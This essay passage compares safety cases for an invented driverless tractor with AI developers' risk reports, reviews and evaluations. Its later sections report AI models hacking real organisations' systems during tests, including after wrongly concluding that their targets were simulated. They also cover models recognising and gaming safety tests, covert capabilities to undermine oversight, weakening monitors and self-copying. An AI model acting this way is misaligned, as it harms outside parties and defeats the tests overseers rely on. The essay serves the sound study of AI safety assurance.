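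If a person were walking towards the invented tractor, the same one-second delay would use up 5.8 m of its 9.7 m hazard zone. If a manufacturer wants fewer full stops, it is safer for the machine to slow down at the first weak detection and stop if the next frames confirm the detection. A false alarm then slows the machine for a few seconds.

### Restarting

A tractor that has stopped for somebody shouldn't drive on just because the detector no longer reports them. The person may have crouched behind a wheel or crawled under the implement to pull out a branch.

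Another of the scanner's manuals, SICK's *outdoorScan3 Core I/O* (2022), requires a separate command to start the machine after the protective device has been reset. The device may reset itself only if nobody can be in the hazardous area without triggering it, or if something else ensures that the area is empty. A camera-based tractor can hardly meet the first condition, because its detector misses some people and may have no view beneath the implement.

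For the invented tractor, a protective stop should therefore last until somebody has checked recent pictures from all sides. The tractor should then sound its horn, wait several seconds and check the zone again before it moves. Radar could help monitor the space the cameras can't see. Inxpect's system, for example, can block a restart while it detects movement in the danger area, although someone lying unconscious might not move enough to be detected.

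Slowdowns can end automatically once the warning zone is clear, because the tractor has kept moving and its sensors have monitored the area the whole time. Stops caused by rain alone could also end automatically if the sensors kept a clear view of the area close to the machine. If they lost that view for ten minutes, someone could have walked up undetected.

### When stopping is not safe

Stopping is usually the right response in a field, but not everywhere. A tractor halfway over a railway crossing has to clear it. A grain cart that brakes suddenly beside a combine may be hit by the vehicle behind. On a wet slope, hard braking can lock the wheels and make the tractor slide. The manufacturer can avoid some of these cases by having a person drive across roads and railways. For the rest, the manufacturer has to decide in advance where the tractor may stop and what it should do elsewhere. The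 implement needs a separate rule, since a powered rotor that keeps turning can injure people even when the tractor is stationary.

The hardest decision in designing a fallback is what the machine should do after a collision. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but struck her, and she ended up underneath. It stopped briefly, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) while trying to pull over.

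Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor collision, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard. Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. One camera still showed the legs of the woman the car had hit, but the software didn't track her as a person. Cruise later recalled the software on its 950 cars so that they would remain stopped after a similar crash.

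A tractor seldom blocks traffic, so it has less need than a road vehicle to move after a collision. It should cut power to the implement and stay where it is until somebody on site has looked underneath. It also shouldn't raise or lower the implement, because either movement could further injure a trapped person.

This rule needs a trigger that works when the detector has lost the person. The trigger could be pressure on a bumper, an unexpected jolt, or the detector's tracking record. If the detector was tracking somebody 2 m from the tractor and they vanish from the image without walking away, the tractor should respond as if they are underneath it.

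## What carries over to safety arguments for general AI systems

Developers of general-purpose AI have borrowed the safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Their systems, including the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions, write software and increasingly work as agents that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. A safety case for such a system needs a much broader top claim than the tractor's limit of one contact per million hours.

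### Safety cases and risk reports

Two papers from 2024 set the pattern. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguished four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

| Argument | What the developer claims | Nearest equivalent for a field machine |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried | A robot too light and slow to injure anyone |
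| Control | It might try, but safeguards would stop it | A fence or a bumper |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause one, but it won't | A detector that reliably finds people |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe | None |

They also gave 16 examples and graded them on how soon a developer could use them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. None of the arguments in their chart got full marks on all three.

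Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, expected early safety cases to rely on inability, for example by showing that a model had not crossed a set capability threshold. Such arguments stop working as models improve, so developers need an argument that is harder to make just as the risks increase. A manufacturer can keep using an inability argument for a weeding robot by keeping the robot small, but AI developers compete by making their models more capable.

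*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli et al., 2025) proposes a single approach for both narrow and general-purpose AI, which covers the whole system and its setting as well as the model. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby worried that developers define "the system" too narrowly and don't explain well enough which risks are tolerable. A tractor manufacturer would define the system too narrowly if its safety case covered the network but left out the remote reviewer who restarts the machine.

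In 2026, the nearest thing to a published safety case is usually called a risk report. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released a trial version in 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues). It put the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

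Anthropic's August 2026 report rates this risk as low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a walk-through on the web forum LessWrong, explains the report's structure. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. It then treats the risk as a product of factors, including how likely a given kind of misalignment is and how likely the company is to stop the harm. The tractor's safety case also multiplied factors, but it used numbers, while Anthropic uses ratings such as "low" and "somewhat low", which have no defined product.

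Much of the report depends on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing. Anthropic has seen no severe misalignment, which is good evidence that there is little of it if the claim is true, but much weaker evidence if the claim is false. A tractor manufacturer would be in the same position if it assumed that its footage showed every person the detector missed.

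Other developers also publish evidence. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reported OpenAI's disclosures about its models and the company's view that the industry had not solved its problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

### Who checks the argument

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 4.6, grades every major claim in the report. METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals. It also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own was a small survey of employees.

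These reviews differed in how much the reviewers could see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. METR saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

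The redactions matter because the reviewers and the company did not fully agree. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers accepted that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public report said AI was "not yet" speeding up its research by a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Members of the public can't check either estimate, but they do learn that an outsider saw the evidence and partly disagreed, which is more than buyers of driverless tractors usually learn.

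Developers also lack a detailed standard to check their work against. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, wants to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute will not try to mandate requirements.

### Stating the conditions of use

The tractor's safety case covers tilling open fields at up to 15 km/h in declared conditions. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for American defence systems, similarly limits its top claim to a system "operating within its defined scope".

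Four security incidents show what can happen when nobody checks that the conditions hold. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems while being tested on their hacking skills. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the incidents. A second search, of about 481 million, found no others as serious.

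This lesson carries over to general AI systems, including the harder part, which is checking that the stated conditions hold. Just as a tractor declared safe only in clear air has to detect fog, a developer that declares a test safe only offline has to check that the test is offline. Some conditions are entirely outside the developer's control. METR wanted Anthropic's argument to state that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale, because such a company might have weaker safeguards.

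### Varying the test

A network that had learned to recognise only a plastic barrel could have passed a draft safety test for farm machines, so a fixed test object is a poor basis for a safety claim. Anthropic generates many of its alignment test scenarios anew for each run, much as a test centre might use a different dummy every time. This makes a model less likely to pass just because similar scenarios appeared in its training.

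METR nevertheless expected models to recognise the scenarios as artificial. A test centre with a thousand dummies has the same problem if they all have stiff arms. Varying the tests keeps a model from learning one particular test, but it doesn't make the tests resemble real use.

### Small clean tests and average scores

UK AISI ran one hacking exercise on Claude Mythos 5 a total of 43 times in July 2026, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of the runs. Suppose the institute had stopped after ten runs. At a rate of nine in 43, there was about a 10% chance that all ten would have been clean:

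(34/43)¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

Even 43 clean runs would have left an upper limit of about 7%, by the same 3/n rule that applies to the tractor.

Long use without accidents can mislead in the same way. METR wrote that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without major incidents. That record is good evidence against problems that any user could trigger, but much weaker evidence about sabotage of AI research, because few users give a model the opportunity. Deere's 500,000 hours of autonomous spraying have a similar weakness as evidence, because the number of encounters with people is unknown.

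An average score can also hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, those five averaged 85.8%. They scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they were able to answer the questions but didn't do so every time.

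The selection of questions makes these models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong. Adding extra people lying in stubble to a detector test would have a similar effect.

Scattered errors are in one respect easier to handle than a detector's misses. A user can ask a question several times and compare the answers, whereas a detector's misses tend to continue from one frame to the next. But comparing answers works only before anyone acts on them, so it doesn't help if an agent deletes the wrong files on its first try.

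### Protection outside the model

A fence or a bumper protects people whom the tractor's neural network fails to detect. The clearest equivalent for general AI systems is a blocked network connection. A model without a connection can't attack a stranger's computer, even if it wrongly concludes that the stranger isn't real. UK AISI used to allow internet access by default in its hacking tests, but stopped after the Mythos 5 incident. In the four earlier incidents, Claude had only been told that there was no connection, which did not block its access.

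Many other safeguards are also AI. A telecoms engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) argued that the AI that produces a guardrail should be separate from the AI that the guardrail applies to, much as programmers shouldn't be the only ones to test their own code. That separation is sensible, but two models trained on similar text may share blind spots, just as thick dust can defeat two different sensors at once.

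Developers typically have one AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The institute's tests indicate that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. A monitor that depends on what the monitored model writes is therefore a poor substitute for protection that works regardless of the model's reasoning.

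Independent protection carries over only in part to general AI systems, because it can stop them from doing their job. A fence doesn't reduce a wheat field's yield, but an agent without internet access can't book a flight or fix a customer's server. The developer has to give up some independent protection to have a working product.

### Updates as changes to the argument

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 with a system card, a technical document that presented the alignment risk as a "delta", or change from an earlier assessment. Mowshowitz (2026) devoted a section of his commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, to this. The same approach is recommended for the tractor, where retraining the network reopens only some parts of the safety case.

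When a new model replaces an old one, it is hard to know how much of the old evidence still applies. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to make dangerous goals very unlikely. METR thought the changes in scale and training might be too large for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance. A tractor manufacturer can at least replay every stored encounter through a new network, whereas replaying old prompts gives an AI developer less evidence, because the rest of a recording no longer applies once the new agent takes a different first step.

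Reviews also take time. The August report covered models up to 15 July, METR published its reviews in October and November, and by 9 November Anthropic was selling newer models. A manufacturer that retrains its detector every few years could wait for its assessor.

### Open-ended use and harm that nobody has agreed to count

Engineers could list the tractor's operating conditions, although there were too many combinations to test. No such list exists for a system that people use to write contracts, diagnose faults and run other software. A developer can list dangers instead, as Anthropic did with its eight pathways. According to the LessWrong walk-through, the argument that these eight are enough amounts to saying that the company tried its best to think of others. The tractor's engineers may also overlook a posture, but they know they are trying to prevent a machine from hitting a person.

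For general AI, researchers do not even agree on which harms a safety argument should cover. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that Clymer and colleagues counted only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, while Buhl and colleagues considered a broader range of hazards. They ask whether a model with the wrong goal becomes hazardous only when the expected damage reaches the billions, and who decides this. Clymer and colleagues' definition would exclude, for example, a chatbot whose flattery drives a disturbed user into a crisis.

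Without an agreed harm, general AI systems have no equivalent of the tractor's one contact per million hours. They also have no agreed equivalent of an encounter, and dividing incidents by conversations would count a recipe request the same as a night's unsupervised work on a bank's software. METR complained that Anthropic never specified what frequency or kind of misaligned behaviour would be compatible with dangerous goals, so it is unclear which test results would have changed the company's conclusion.

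The usual way to weigh cost against risk also fails. Feakins and colleagues note that if a release had even a tiny chance of ending humanity, the severity in a conventional risk assessment would appear to be infinite. The British ALARP principle, which they suggest eases the problem, doesn't help much because no safeguard costs too much compared with an infinite loss. A developer following the principle literally could never release anything.

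### When stopping doesn't help

When person detection is uncertain, a tractor can stop, which is nearly always safe in a field. A chatbot can similarly refuse to answer, which works well for a single dangerous question but also turns away people with legitimate questions. Stopping can be less safe for an agent, because halting halfway through moving a company's records from one database to another may leave both unusable.

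Some harms also remove the means of stopping them. Anthropic treats irreversible threats separately from reversible ones, and its main examples are a model that copies itself to outside computers and one that keeps running unnoticed inside the company. Someone can walk up to a runaway tractor and cut the fuel, but may not know where a copied model is running. Instructions for making a weapon also stay useful after the model that wrote them has been switched off.

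### Models that recognise tests

A person detector gives the same image the same score on a test track and on a farm. A general model responds to the whole situation, including any clues that the situation isn't real, so it can behave differently in a test.

Such suspicion is now common. In 96% of cases in UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures, which come from reading the model's internal states as well as its text. Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this shape a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test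 awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and suspects one in 96% of runs. A developer that completes 3,000 runs without a problem might claim an upper limit of 3/3,000, or 0.1%, on the failure rate. But only 120 of those runs show how the model behaves when it suspects nothing, so the limit for such runs is 3/120, or 2.5%, which is 25 times higher. Real models may suspect a test without changing their behaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness affects behaviour.

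The few measurements differ on the direction of the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in a situation that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying the situation was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Adding the line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2) from 34% to 7% of runs, but cheating by Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and its author calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a test can make a model look safer than it is, and that a single update can introduce this problem.

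Hsu and Arnesen (2026), at OpenAI, found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score, but a correct explanation of the test's purpose raised the score and a wrong one lowered it. The two results may be compatible, since peralice's added line also revealed what the benchmark measured.

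A model can also mistake reality for a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the July incident in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence of a failure even when the model writes that nothing is real.

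The best remedy so far is to track the gap between tests and real use directly, as OpenAI has started to do. This resembles the paired trials with volunteers and dummies. Tracking the gap works for decisions that come up every day, such as whether to heed a warning. It can't settle whether a model would sabotage safety research, because a developer can't wait for real cases to compare with the staged ones.

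### The dispute over transfer

Feakins and colleagues, who are safety engineers and lawyers, believe that their field's methods can transfer to AI, but that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. They argue that many AI safety cases amount to saying that the developer tested a finished model and found nothing wrong. Engineers call an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in testing. Equivalent safety work for AI would start before training, for example by considering which data could teach a model to help with biological weapons, and continue until the developer retires the model.

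They also see a possible parallel between industrial safety levels and the capability levels at which AI developers promise stronger safeguards. The tractor is a reason not to rely on that comparison, because its hardware could reach level e while its detector missed far too many people. An AI developer could likewise put every promised safeguard in place and still not know how often the model misbehaves.

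Critics think safety cases can do harm. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that they worsen developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that testing can stop once a developer has a single compelling case. Feakins and colleagues answer that this objection misreads safety engineering, which requires work until the system goes out of service, and that Greenblatt is describing badly made cases. Their answer is right about safety engineering as textbooks describe it, but in practice even an industry with decades of experience produced a bad safety case for the Nimrod, and AI developers have about two years of experience.

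In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR found significant weaknesses in the reasoning behind several claims but still agreed with the conclusion, partly because nothing had gone badly wrong since release. Because Anthropic had written its claims down separately, METR could identify the weak ones and recommend work to strengthen them, such as a deeper investigation of test awareness. It could not have done this with a general assurance that the model was safe. A critic could still say that the argument did little to support the conclusion, since METR accepted it partly on other grounds.

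The case for transferring the method is therefore strongest where it exposes missing evidence. It is weakest where readers accept the verdict without examining the evidence behind it. A car engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* works towards one failure per 100 million hours, and a reader used to such figures may think "low risk" means something similar. Developers could reduce this false comfort by stating in advance which observations would make them withdraw each claim. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) already asks engineers to consider counterclaims explicitly. In a risk report, for example, a company could state the rate of deception in tests above which it would stop calling the risk low.
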